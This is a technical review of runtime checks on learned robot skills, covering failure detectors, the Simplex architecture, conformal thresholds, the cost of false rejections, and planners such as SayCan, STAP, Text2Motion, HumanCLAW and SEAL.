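# Runtime checks on learned robot skills: does the chosen skill fit the goal, and what happens when it does not

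## What is checked, when, and what a wrong rejection costs

A runtime check tests, while a robot or vehicle is operating, whether a learned behaviour should start, should continue or has completed its task. Many robots now choose among several such behaviours as they operate. A behaviour that worked in the laboratory can fail in a kitchen that differs from its training data, or it can run smoothly and produce a result nobody asked for. Runtime checks are meant to catch both problems, but every check sometimes stops a run that was going well.

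Systems of this kind usually have two levels. A higher-level planner, called the orchestrator, breaks a request into subgoals and calls a skill for each. A skill is a learned low-level behaviour, such as grasping or walking forward. Each skill contains a policy, a learned function that turns observations into actions. If a household robot is asked to fetch a can of tomato soup from a shelf, the orchestrator might call one skill to drive to the shelf, another to grasp the can and a third to hand it over. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes both language models that select the skills and vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

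Robot tasks are divided into short skills because small errors compound when one policy runs a whole task, and short skills are more dependable step by step, as Agia (2026) explains in the dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. But a chain can fail even when every skill in it works alone, because one skill may leave an object or the arm where the next skill cannot use it.

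### Three faults

A robot's gripper may close without the can in it. Gao and colleagues discuss a similar case with a cup and note that a missed grasp can have several causes: the robot's estimate of the position may have been out of date, the grip may have been wrong for the object, or the motion may have come too late. It helps to distinguish three faults when choosing what to do next. First, the input may be out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained, for example because someone has hung a coloured lamp over the shelf. Second, the skill may have no chance of succeeding from the present state, because a row of jars blocks the arm or the shelf is empty. Third, the skill may work but serve the wrong subgoal, so that the robot fetches the wrong can.

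Unfamiliarity is the easiest of these to measure, since it takes only a record of successful runs for comparison. *SAFE* (2025) describes detectors of this type as counting any deviation from that record as a failure. But unfamiliarity can be a poor predictor of failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, on simulated tabletop tasks, with 100 runs for each image condition. It succeeded in 57% of runs with unaltered camera images, 17% with a black rectangle over part of the image, and 100% with rescaled colours. The improvement with rescaled colours is hard to explain, and all the runs share one random seed, so the rates are a poor guide to OpenVLA in general. Still, a detector of altered images would have stopped all 100 successful runs with rescaled colours and missed the 43 failures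 with unaltered images. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead targets only unfamiliarity that is likely to hurt the policy, and looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, after which errors tend to compound beyond recovery.

A skill with no chance of success can look normal while it runs. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robustness test for VLAs, removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the model still went through the whole grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. Other hopeless states are harder to spot. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned relative of OpenVLA. It saved the complete state of the simulator and policy every few steps, then let the policy continue from each saved point several times. In 52 of the 66 runs, it found no point at which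 the policy had an even chance of finishing, by a deliberately cautious estimate. An alarm in such a run helps only if the orchestrator has something else to call.

The wrong-subgoal fault has drawn the most attention lately, because the newest policies are prone to it. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) told π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, to put a plate on a cabinet. It could put the familiar bowl there instead, with a clean grasp and a smooth path. The paper distinguishes nuisance changes, such as a reworded instruction, which leave the practised action right, from counterfactual changes, such as swapped objects, which make it wrong. Success rates fell far less under the nuisance changes. In 381 probes with altered scenes or instructions, 69% of runs followed some familiar behaviour, 4% broke down into incoherent motion, and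 27% did what the change required or came close. The policy did respond to what it saw, and followed a target that the researchers had moved by 10 cm. In all nine probes where they both swapped and shifted the objects, the arm tracked the shifted object in the familiar place and left the named one alone.

Other tests gave similar results. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the researchers changed the requested object from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in one scene and made similar swaps in others. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original action. *LIBERO-PRO* reports that models moved in almost the same way when the instruction was random letters. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped the positions of the target and another object for six VLAs. Five of them closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position, and the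 sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. Inside π0.5, the attention tied to the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm still mostly went to the old one. By blocking connections inside the model, Zhang and colleagues traced this conflict to two routes from instruction to action, one through the image and one direct. Blocking the route through the image reduced correct reaches from 29 (on a stricter count) to none, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64.

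Evidence that a model has located the right object is therefore weak evidence that the arm will go there. Because the arm moves smoothly even when it pursues the wrong subgoal, a detector that looks for jerky or unusual motion has little to detect. The check needs to take the subgoal as an input and compare it with something in the scene.

### Points of checking, and fallbacks

A check before the skill starts can test its preconditions, which must hold for the skill to have a chance of working, such as the can being on the shelf, the arm being able to reach it, and the gripper being empty. A check can also use predicted outcomes after the policy has proposed its next movements but before the motors carry them out. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does this with a detector that learns to recognize trouble from successful and failed runs, and a predictor that forecasts how the scene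 will look to the detector after the proposed actions.

During execution, the check monitors the run itself. Agia distinguishes between a policy that acts erratically, with plans that contradict each other from one moment to the next, and one that acts steadily but makes no progress, such as when a robot stalls with its hand against the shelf. Erratic motion can cause a collision, so it needs an alarm within moments. A stall is less urgent, so there is time to query a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. VLMs are often used as the verifier, the component that gives the verdict.

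When a skill stops, two questions remain. The first is whether the skill's postcondition holds, meaning the state that counts as success. Gao and colleagues remark that a robot can perform every washing motion correctly and still hold a dirty cup, so cleanliness needs a criterion that the robot can observe. The second is whether the next skill can succeed from the state the first one left. A can held upside down satisfies "grasp the can" but may cause "put it on the table" to fail.

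The later a check runs, the more evidence it has, but the fewer options remain for responding to a failure. Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the failure it predicts, and a correct alarm with no lead time is of little use. A check can make two kinds of error. A false rejection, which papers on failure detectors call a false alarm, stops or repeats behaviour that would have succeeded or already had. A missed failure occurs when the check accepts behaviour that fails.

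A system's fallback is what it does after a rejection. It may retry the skill, choose another one, stop in a safe position, hand control to a simpler controller or call a person. The literature that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues review also describes switching to a stronger policy, rewinding the robot to an earlier state known to be safe, running a scripted recovery, or resetting the scene and starting over. They tested one script themselves, in which the arm freezes, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, and pulls back, and then the policy resumes. With the script available, 34 of the 66 failed runs contained at least one point from which success was likely, against 14 when the policy could only carry on. When they weakened the same policy with noise, the script reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 of 87 to 41.

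### The Simplex architecture

Control engineering has an older and stricter version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

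Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, first explains the idea with sorting. A fast sorting program of unknown quality is paired with a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs under a timer and cannot add, delete or alter items, and a quick check then tests whether its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program is used instead. The result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program. A physical system is harder because nobody can tell from a single motor command whether it is correct. Sha therefore allows the system to execute a doubtful command as long as the simple controller can still handle the resulting state.

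When to switch to the simple controller depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the simple controller, after taking over, keeps the system within its safety limits for good. A car one metre from a wall at high speed has not yet broken a limit, but its state is not recoverable because it cannot stop in time. The switch must therefore happen while the simple controller can still recover, well before the system breaks a safety limit.

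*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example of a runtime check. A neural network keeps a rod balanced upright at the end of a motor-driven arm, with a standard linear controller as backup. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor computes xᵀPx, where the vector x contains the two angles and their speeds, and the matrix P describes an ellipsoid of states from which the linear controller can restore balance. The result is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When it reaches 1, the monitor switches from the network to the linear controller. It switches back only when the value has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching at the edge. The monitor also checks for late output from the network. When the researchers pushed the rod, the network drove it towards a fall, the linear controller stopped the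 fall, and the network resumed control.

Strictly, the monitor should test the predicted next state, since one bad command could carry the rod from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the backup cannot recover it. Nesti and colleagues omitted this test because computing time was short, their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and the problem never arose in their experiments. Other designs shrink the recoverable region by the distance the system could cover in one time step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof that the backup is safe with checks at run time. Aircraft also use a monitor with a backup. In the ground-collision avoidance system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

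For learned skills, it is hard to describe the region of recoverable states, and recent Simplex research still treats this as the bottleneck. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes essentially this point, that the switching rule can be no better than the description of that region. A balanced rod has four state variables and known equations, but nobody has equations for a gripper reaching between jars. The closest substitute is a measurement by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who define a recoverability horizon as the last saved point in a run at which some available fallback, or carrying on, still has a good chance of success. Among the failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT that had such a point, the median horizon for carrying on was step 44 out of 220. Every failure detector they tried raised the alarm after the horizon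 more often than not. Alarms at random moments were also late in about 73% of cases, which suggests that the window is short and that the detectors are not uniquely slow. With the recovery script, some runs went from recoverable to unrecoverable and back again, so the region may not have the clear boundary that Simplex relies on.

### Setting a threshold, and what repetition does to it

The pendulum's limit of 1 follows from the equations of motion, but a learned detector's score has no such physical meaning, so its threshold has to come from data. The usual method is split conformal prediction. It might use 50 successful runs that played no part in training the detector. Each run gets one score, such as the detector's highest output during that run. For a false-rejection target of 10%, (50 + 1) × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score. The system rejects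 any later run whose score exceeds it.

The 51 counts the 50 calibration runs plus the next successful run. If that run resembles the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the joint ranking. Five of those places lie above the 46th calibration score, so the chance of a false rejection is 5 in 51, or 9.8%. Using the 45th score would leave six places above it and raise the chance to 11.8%. Stricter targets need more runs. For a 1% target, none of the 50 scores can serve as the threshold because the required rank would be 51, and at least 99 runs are needed.

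The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 50 can do worse. It also covers only false rejections, so a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it while catching about one failure in ten. Most importantly, it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs (technically, that they are exchangeable with them). Mahato and Ren warn that the guarantee may not hold if the conditions of use change or if successive moments depend on each other. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, one detector with a 5% target for false rejections stopped 26.5% of the successful held-out runs.

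Using each run's highest score matters because a threshold that rarely causes a false rejection on a single check can often cause one over a whole run. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of the time and a run contains 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. To keep that chance to 10%, each check could wrongly reject only about once in a thousand times. Real checks a fraction of a second apart are far from independent, and their errors cluster, so the chance for the whole run is usually lower, but it can still be high. Mahato and Ren set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from individual steps with unaltered images. In runs that failed, their best detector ranked dangerous steps above safe ones almost perfectly (0.972 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the unaltered runs, it gave 3.32 separate warnings per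 run, although warnings were active for under 3% of the steps. Some of those warnings may have been right, since unaltered runs can fail too, but an orchestrator that stopped for each one would complete few tasks. *PREFAIL* (2026) notes that detectors of unfamiliarity tend to flag runs as failures early on, even though some methods let the threshold vary over the course of a run.

### When a check raises success

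Whether a check is worth having depends on how good the skill already is. Let p be the skill's success rate without any check, d the share of failures that the check catches, and f the false-rejection rate over the whole run. Let r_f be the fallback's success rate when it takes over where the skill would have failed, and r_s its success rate where the skill would have succeeded.

Without the check the robot succeeds with probability p. With it, a run that was going to succeed either passes, with probability 1 − f, or goes to the fallback and succeeds with probability r_s. A run that was going to fail now succeeds if the check catches it and the fallback works, which happens with probability d·r_f. Adding these up and subtracting p leaves the change in success:

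(1 − p)·d·r_f − p·f·(1 − r_s)

The left-hand term represents failures that the check turns into successes, and the right-hand term represents successes that it turns into failures. Suppose a check catches 80% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of good runs. The fallback succeeds in 50% of the runs where the skill would have failed and 70% of the runs where the skill would have succeeded. The table shows the resulting counts per 1,000 runs.

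| Skill's success rate | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Net change | Highest false-rejection rate that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 13.5 | +26.5 | 14.8% |
| 95% | 20 | 14.3 | +5.8 | 7.0% |
| 98% | 8 | 14.7 | −6.7 | 2.7% |
| 99% | 4 | 14.9 | −10.9 | 1.3% |

The same check raises a skill's success rate from 90% to about 92.7%, but lowers it from 98% to 97.3% for a more reliable skill. Above about 96.4%, the check lowers the success rate, so a team that improves its policy and keeps the old check can do worse than it would with no check.

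*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in language-model agents. A second model predicted failure and either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Its predictions were good, scoring 0.94 on the ranking scale above. On a set of questions that the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered correctly 64% of the time, even the best intervention lowered accuracy to 38.5%. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents mostly fail, the best result was a gain of 2.8 points. The paper uses the formula above with the terms merged. Interventions help when the failure rate exceeds D/(R + D), where R is the share of failures they turn into successes and D is the share of successes they turn into failures. A 50-task pilot on ALFWorld gave R = 12% and D = 56%, and the agent's 89% failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%. The paper recommends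 running such a pilot before switching on any intervention. This seems sensible for robots too, though a robot's mistakes are harder to undo than a line of text.

For robots the closest evidence is again the work of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, whose model measures cost, whereas the formula measures success. In their model an alarm stops the run, someone resets the scene, and the robot tries again until it succeeds. A reset costs one unit and a typical successful run costs a tenth of that. Stopping a doomed run saves the time it would have wasted, while a false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt. OpenVLA-OFT fails in 13.7% of runs, or 0.159 times for each success. Stopping a failure at the very first step saves about 0.23 units, and a false alarm costs roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would therefore raise the total cost if it gave false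 alarms in more than about 3% of good runs. For π0.5 the limit is nearer 2%. For a real detector, which tracked the time since the arm last moved appreciably, the limit was 1.01%, but its false alarm rate was 7.25%. It caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, after most of the time had been spent. None of the detectors lowered costs on either policy at full strength, although they mostly did well on the usual measures of detection quality. One detector saved a little on a policy weakened until it failed in 34% of runs.

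These results come from a simulator in which every failure was a timeout, which does no damage, and the researchers chose the penalties themselves. The formula counts finished tasks but leaves out harm avoided. In the 98% row of the table, the check reduces the number of finished tasks by about seven per 1,000 runs and interrupts 16 of the 20 runs that were heading for failure. The check is a nuisance if those failures only leave soup cans on the shelf, but seven unfinished tasks are a small loss if some of the failures would involve an arm striking a person.

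## Checking a skill before it starts: Text2Motion

A check that runs before the robot moves has to rely on a prediction of how the skill will go, and these predictions tend to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where a check would be most useful.

### Scoring the next skill

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) described SayCan, an early check of this kind, on a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the robot has none. SayCan therefore restricts the model to a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up an apple. The model gives each skill a probability of being a useful next step. A value function, learned from attempts scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed in the current state.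 SayCan multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, and repeats until the best option is "done". If no apple is in view, picking one up scores low even if it would be useful, so the robot looks for one first.

Human raters judged the results on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of the plans were correct and 74% of the runs succeeded. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. It fell most, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions whose right answer depended on the state of the robot and the room, such as putting a drink on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. Ahn and colleagues traced 65% of the errors made with the value functions in use to the language model and 35% to the value functions. Better language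 models should reduce the first group of errors but won't affect the second.

SayCan's score also covers only the next skill. *STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an L-shaped hook. A block lies beyond the arm's reach, so the robot must pick up the hook and use it to pull the block closer. Many grasps will lift the hook, but some won't let it reach the block. A check on the first skill cannot distinguish these grasps, because picking up the hook succeeds either way. A check on the second skill can reject the pull, but by then the robot is holding the hook in the wrong place. To prevent this, the robot must consider the pull when it chooses the grasp.

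### Scoring the whole sequence

STAP, the method that Agia and colleagues propose, does this by scoring a whole sequence of skills before the first one runs. Each skill has a policy that chooses a few settings, such as where and at what angle to grip, and a motion routine that carries them out. It also has a Q-function, which estimates the chance of success for a given state and given settings, and a dynamics model, which predicts the state that the skill will leave behind. The researchers train all of these separately for each skill. For a sequence of H skills, the estimated chance that all of them succeed is

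Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

Here s₁ is the current state, s₂ is the predicted state after the first skill, and so on. The a's are the skills' settings. Multiplying is valid if each skill's chance of success depends only on its starting state and its own settings.

Suppose the robot has to pick up the hook, pull the block closer and put the hook down. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect of two different grasps.

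| Grasp on the hook | Pick up hook | Pull block | Put hook down | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the bend | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Near the end of the handle | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A method that scores only the next skill chooses the first grasp, because 0.98 is higher than 0.93, but the product is four times as high for the second. Adding the values would work less well than multiplying them, because one certain failure ruins the task but barely changes the sum. For example, a plan with nine skills valued at 1 and one at 0 has a sum of 9, as does a plan with ten skills valued at 0.9, but the first is certain to fail and the second has a 35% chance of success.

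To find good settings, STAP samples many combinations close to those the policies suggest, keeps the best, and samples again around them. On two fairly simple simulated tasks, this nearly matched a planner that tested candidate actions in the simulator, and ran about 10,000 times faster. But those tasks were a weak test of looking ahead, because executing each skill greedily also did well.

### From an instruction to a plan

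STAP needs to be given the sequence of skills. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) added a language model that proposes sequences from an instruction in ordinary language, and a test of whether the predicted result satisfies that instruction. The test matters because a plan can be plausible and easy to carry out without satisfying the instruction. If two dishes are on the table and the instruction is to move all the dishes to the sink, a plan that moves only one may still score very well.

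Text2Motion describes the scene to the language model using three predicates: one object is on another, one is under another, or one is in the robot's hand. The model then writes the goal in the same form. If the scene contains a yellow, a blue and a red box, the instruction "push two of the boxes under the rack" has three acceptable goals, one for each pair of boxes. Text2Motion uses hand-written rules to check whether a predicate holds. For example, an object counts as in hand when it is above a certain height, and as on another object when it is higher than the other, their bounding boxes intersect and it is not in hand.

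Next, the language model proposes five complete skill sequences. STAP optimizes the settings for each sequence and predicts the state after every skill. Text2Motion keeps a sequence only if some predicted state satisfies one of the goals, and it removes any skills after that state. It then discards sequences that contain an unfamiliar skill, using the filter described below, and selects the remaining sequence with the highest product of Q-values.

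If the planner rejects every sequence, it switches to a more cautious search, in which the language model proposes five candidates for the next skill only. Like SayCan, the planner multiplies each candidate's usefulness by its Q-value, but it evaluates the candidate as part of the plan so far, optimizing the settings of earlier skills to suit it. It adds the best candidate to the plan, predicts the resulting state and asks the language model for complete sequences again from that state. All of this happens before the robot moves. During execution, STAP recalculates the settings of the remaining skills after each step, but the sequence stays fixed.

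The test relies on the inferred goal being correct, and one of the worked examples in the language model's prompt has an incomplete goal. The instruction is to put the blue box under the rack and finish with the hook on the table, but the listed goal covers only the box. The example plan ends by putting the hook down. A planner that stops as soon as the listed goal holds would skip that step and leave the hook in the gripper, even though every check had passed.

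### The filter for unfamiliar skills

The Q-functions have precision and recall above 95% on inputs like those they were trained on. Their training data contain successful and failed attempts at sensible requests, such as picking up a box, but no attempts to pick up the table. A language model sometimes proposes picking up the table, or putting down a dish that the robot is not holding. Nothing in training pushed the Q-function's output towards zero for such inputs, so the output is an extrapolation and can be close to 1. Lin and colleagues found that some of these requests received high values and that the planner then selected them. The search probably makes this worse, because it looks for the highest score among 100,000 sampled combinations of settings per sequence and is likely to find an erroneous peak if one exists.

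The filter uses disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. For each skill the researchers trained eight Q-functions on the same data. On familiar inputs the data force the eight to agree, while on unfamiliar ones they tend to extrapolate differently. Text2Motion computes the variance of the eight estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, at the predicted state and the optimized settings. It treats the skill as out of distribution if

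variance of the eight Q-values ≥ ε

where the threshold ε is 0.10 for picking up, 0.12 for placing, 0.10 for pulling and 0.06 for pushing. One such skill is enough to reject a complete sequence.

If four of the Q-functions give 0.9 and the other four give 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and the filter rejects the action, whichever of the four skills it uses. If seven give 0.9 and one gives 0.1, the variance is 0.07, and the filter rejects a push but accepts the other three skills. The filter cannot detect an error that all eight Q-functions share. If they all give 0.9 for an impossible action, the variance is zero and the action passes.

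To set the thresholds, the researchers generated 100,000 invalid combinations of state and action for each skill. This took less than an hour on one processor because they knew every attempt would fail and didn't need to simulate it. The variances for these invalid inputs were about ten times larger than those for the training data. The researchers chose thresholds between the two, low enough to catch invalid requests and, they judged, high enough to avoid rejecting familiar ones.

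Unlike conformal prediction, this procedure does not start from a tolerated false-rejection rate. It may also make the filter look better than it is, for two reasons. The familiar inputs came from the data used to train the eight Q-functions, which could disagree more on new but ordinary scenes. The unfamiliar inputs were all nonsensical requests, which may be easier to detect than a sensible request in an odd situation, such as picking up a box that has tipped over.

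When the filter removes every complete sequence, the planner signals a failure internally and takes one step of the cautious search. The same filter applies to that step's five candidates, and the published pseudocode has no rule for what happens if it removes them all. If the plan reaches its maximum length without satisfying a goal, Text2Motion stops planning and the robot does nothing. That is safe on a tabletop, but the method has no further fallback, such as asking a person or exploring the scene.

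### Results, and the missing count

Lin and colleagues tested the planner on six simulated tasks with a table, a rack, a hook and coloured boxes, using ten random layouts of each. Some tasks needed six or more skills, and some named only a class of object ("two boxes"), so the planner had to choose which ones to use. In the three hardest tasks, the scene description given to the language model did not include whether a box was within reach, which determined whether the plan needed the hook.

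Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of runs, against 13% for earlier language-based planners. These were versions of SayCan and its successor Inner Monologue, which also feeds descriptions of the scene back to the language model. On the tasks that spelled out a long sequence of steps, these planners completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals but never exceeded 20% success, as would be expected if an early choice spoiled a later skill. Adding the scene descriptions made little difference. Both planners could choose a new skill after a failure, which Text2Motion could not, but this did not measurably help them.

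All the planners used the same filter, skills and Q-functions, so the gap measures the benefit of planning ahead but not the benefit of the filter. The researchers did not test Text2Motion without the filter.

Text2Motion tested the two halves of its planner separately. On the three tasks with uncertain reach, proposing only complete sequences led to a planning failure in 80% of runs. It solved 10% of the runs on the easiest of the three and none on the other two. The step-by-step search found a plan more than 90% of the time and solved 40% to 60% of the runs. Combining the two worked better than either alone. On the three easier tasks, complete sequences did slightly better, since the planner could compare several and pick the safest. Another test compared ways of deciding when to stop. Inferring a goal in advance gave a success rate 10 percentage points higher than SayCan's method, which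 scores "stop" alongside the other skills and picks the highest score.

Even a correct plan can fail when the robot carries it out. Tested separately from states where success was possible, the skill policies succeeded in 99% of pick-ups, 90% of placements, 86% of pulls and 97% of pushes. Fetching two boxes with the hook takes three pick-ups, three placements and one pull. At those average rates, all seven steps would succeed about 61% of the time. Optimizing the settings can improve on the average rates, but a long plan still needs every step to succeed. The language model also caused failures in the step-by-step search, where it sometimes favoured skills that had just appeared in its input and repeated them in a loop. Text2Motion used language models from the GPT-3 era, so current ones would probably propose better sequences.

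The paper divides failed runs into those where the planner found no plan and those where a plan failed in execution. It does not report how often the filter caused the first kind of failure by rejecting a plan that would have worked. Running the rejected plans in the simulator could have supplied this number, and without it nobody can apply the break-even formula to this filter.

The nearest evidence comes from the earlier work on STAP, whose filter estimated each plan's uncertainty by a different method and dropped a fixed number of the most uncertain plans. On a task with familiar objects, the planner succeeded 97% of the time without the filter and slightly less often with it. On a packing task, Agia and colleagues added objects in positions that the skills had never encountered, including blocks stacked up, tipped over or lying behind the robot, and the filter raised success considerably.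 The small loss on familiar objects is consistent with false rejections, since a filter that always drops the same number of plans must drop some even when all of them are sound. Text2Motion's fixed threshold avoids that fault because it can accept every plan.

All of these results also depend on knowing which objects matter and exactly where they are. The Q-functions take positions, orientations and sizes as input, not images. When Lin and colleagues demonstrated the system on a real arm, they located the objects with a depth camera and hand-adjusted colour thresholds. If a coloured lamp caused the camera software to place a box 5 cm from its true position, the filter would receive an ordinary-looking scene and probably not flag it. Agia still assumes known positions in the 2026 account of the method. Speed is also a limit, because each query to the language model took between 2 and 10 seconds.

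### A checklist for the proposed skill

A vision-language model (VLM) can judge a proposed skill from a camera image, with no list of object positions and no Q-functions. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated human body in furnished houses. The body must find an object such as a sofa, walk up to it and, in about half of the episodes, sit on it. Every half-second of simulated time, an off-the-shelf VLM receives the view from the body's eyes and a short written history, then chooses one of eight skills and a setting for it, such as the angle of a turn. A separate motion model turns the choice into movement. The body can bump into furniture but cannot lose its balance, so most failures come from the choice of skill.

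Before the body moves, a verifier asks fixed questions about certain skills.

| Proposed skill | Questions |
|---|---|
| Walk forward | Is the path clear? Would the body hit a wall or furniture? Does walking forward serve the current goal? |
| Stop | Is the whole task complete? Has the body reached or touched the target? |
| Climb up or down | Is there a stair directly underfoot? Does the body face the staircase? |
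| Turn before sitting | Is the body right up against the seat? Would the seat be directly behind it after the turn? |

If the verifier judges the proposed skill unsuitable, it substitutes another from the same set. It uses only the current camera view. Siyao and colleagues found that the main model judged distance less accurately as its history grew, until it might report reaching an object that was still far away. The verifier does not check backward steps, because the camera does not show what is behind the robot.

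The researchers removed the verifier in a test of 100 episodes with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model. The body still found the target about as often, in 51% of episodes instead of 58%. But it reached the target and stopped there in only 2% of episodes, down from 27%, and sat down successfully in none, down from 18.9%. Episodes also ended sooner, after an average of 47.5 steps instead of 78.5, which suggests that much of the verifier's benefit came from its check on stopping. The test cannot confirm this because it removed all the checks at once.

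The result for reaching the target is more convincing than the result for sitting. The sitting percentages correspond to about 53 episodes, so 18.9% is ten successes, and doubling the written history from 10 steps to 20 reduced that to four. The body was in collision during 41% of steps with the verifier and 33% without it, perhaps because episodes with the verifier lasted longer and took the body further into cluttered rooms. The verifier also moderately increased the amount of text the models processed, with about 14% more input per step and about 30% more output.

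Even with the verifier, the best of nine models, Gemini-3.1, completed the full task in only 16.8% of the episodes that required sitting. Across all nine models, the body failed to reach the target in 3,706 episodes after the model had seen and recognized it. In 30% of these, the body stopped more than 20 cm short, so the check on stopping misses many premature stops. In another 20%, it came within 20 cm and kept going. In some of those, the verifier may have wrongly overruled the model's proposal to stop, but Siyao and colleagues do not report how often the verifier replaced a correct choice. A wrong replacement usually does little harm because the model chooses again half a second later, but overruling a correct stop can make the whole episode fail if the body then walks away from its target.

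The checklist's limits are clearest when the body tries to sit down. In 513 episodes the body stopped at the seat but failed to sit on it, and in 58% of those it lowered itself into empty air. The checklist includes the turn before sitting but not sitting itself. Like SayCan's score, it also covers only the skill about to run. Such a verifier could confirm that the path to the hook is clear and that the gripper can close on the hook, yet still approve a grasp that makes the later pull impossible.

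## Checking predicted outcomes against the stated subgoal: SEAL

Some newer policies, called reasoning VLAs, generate a short plan in words and then the movements for its next step. A check can compare the predicted result of those movements with the subgoal stated in the plan. This is useful because the movements can be wrong even when the plan is right. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot asked to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The model writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm then grasps the cream cheese.

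### The gap between plan and action

The training data may explain this mistake. The training instructions on the project page for *Do What You Say* include putting the cream cheese and the butter in the basket together, and putting the soup in by itself, but the soup and the butter appear together only in the test. Reaching for the cream cheese may be another case of the practised routines that Chen and colleagues found in π0.5.

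Wu and colleagues call this problem the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap, meaning the mismatch between a model's written plan and the physical outcome of the actions generated for it. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer. They define a score R(o, ℓ) for how well the observations o that follow the actions satisfy the subgoal ℓ. The gap is small when R is high on average over the policy's random choices and the world's responses. Training teaches the model to copy the text and the movements in demonstrations, with a separate error term for each. Neither term measures whether the outcome matches the text, so training does not maximize R. On familiar tasks, a model trained on the smallest dataset always wrote correct plans, and most failures came from the movements.

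The check compares the predicted outcome with the model's plan, not with the user's request. If the user asked for soup but the model wrote that it needed the cream cheese, the check would pass a clean grasp of the cream cheese. A match between plan and outcome also does not prove that the plan guided the movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) reserves the word "faithful" for reasoning that reflects how the policy actually decides, as distinct from reasoning that only improves performance. When people rated a driving model's reasoning, better reasoning did not consistently go with better trajectories.

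*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) addresses the gap during training, with a single architecture that models the reasoning, the action and the action's predicted consequence. Wu and colleagues' method, SEAL, leaves the trained policy unchanged and checks its output at run time.

### Sampling, predicting and checking

The policy in SEAL is a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide demonstration videos into steps and describe each step in a sentence, then checked the descriptions by hand. After training on the labeled videos, the policy writes the next step as a subgoal, generates movements, and emits a marker before writing again. The marker ends the action sequence for that subgoal, so sequences vary in length.

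For each new subgoal, SEAL samples K candidate action sequences, usually ten, which differ because the policy chooses its movements partly at random. The policy needs an up-to-date camera image to continue, so SEAL has to predict outcomes while it samples. It runs each candidate in its own copy of the simulator and feeds the resulting images back to the policy until the candidate ends.

GPT-4o, a VLM, then acts as the verifier and labels the candidate a success or failure. It receives the text of the subgoal, an image from the start of the episode, and the candidate's final images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. For a picking step, it is prompted to locate the target in the first image, then check whether the gripper securely holds an object of the right shape, such as a can or a box. For a placing step, it checks whether the object is in or on its destination.

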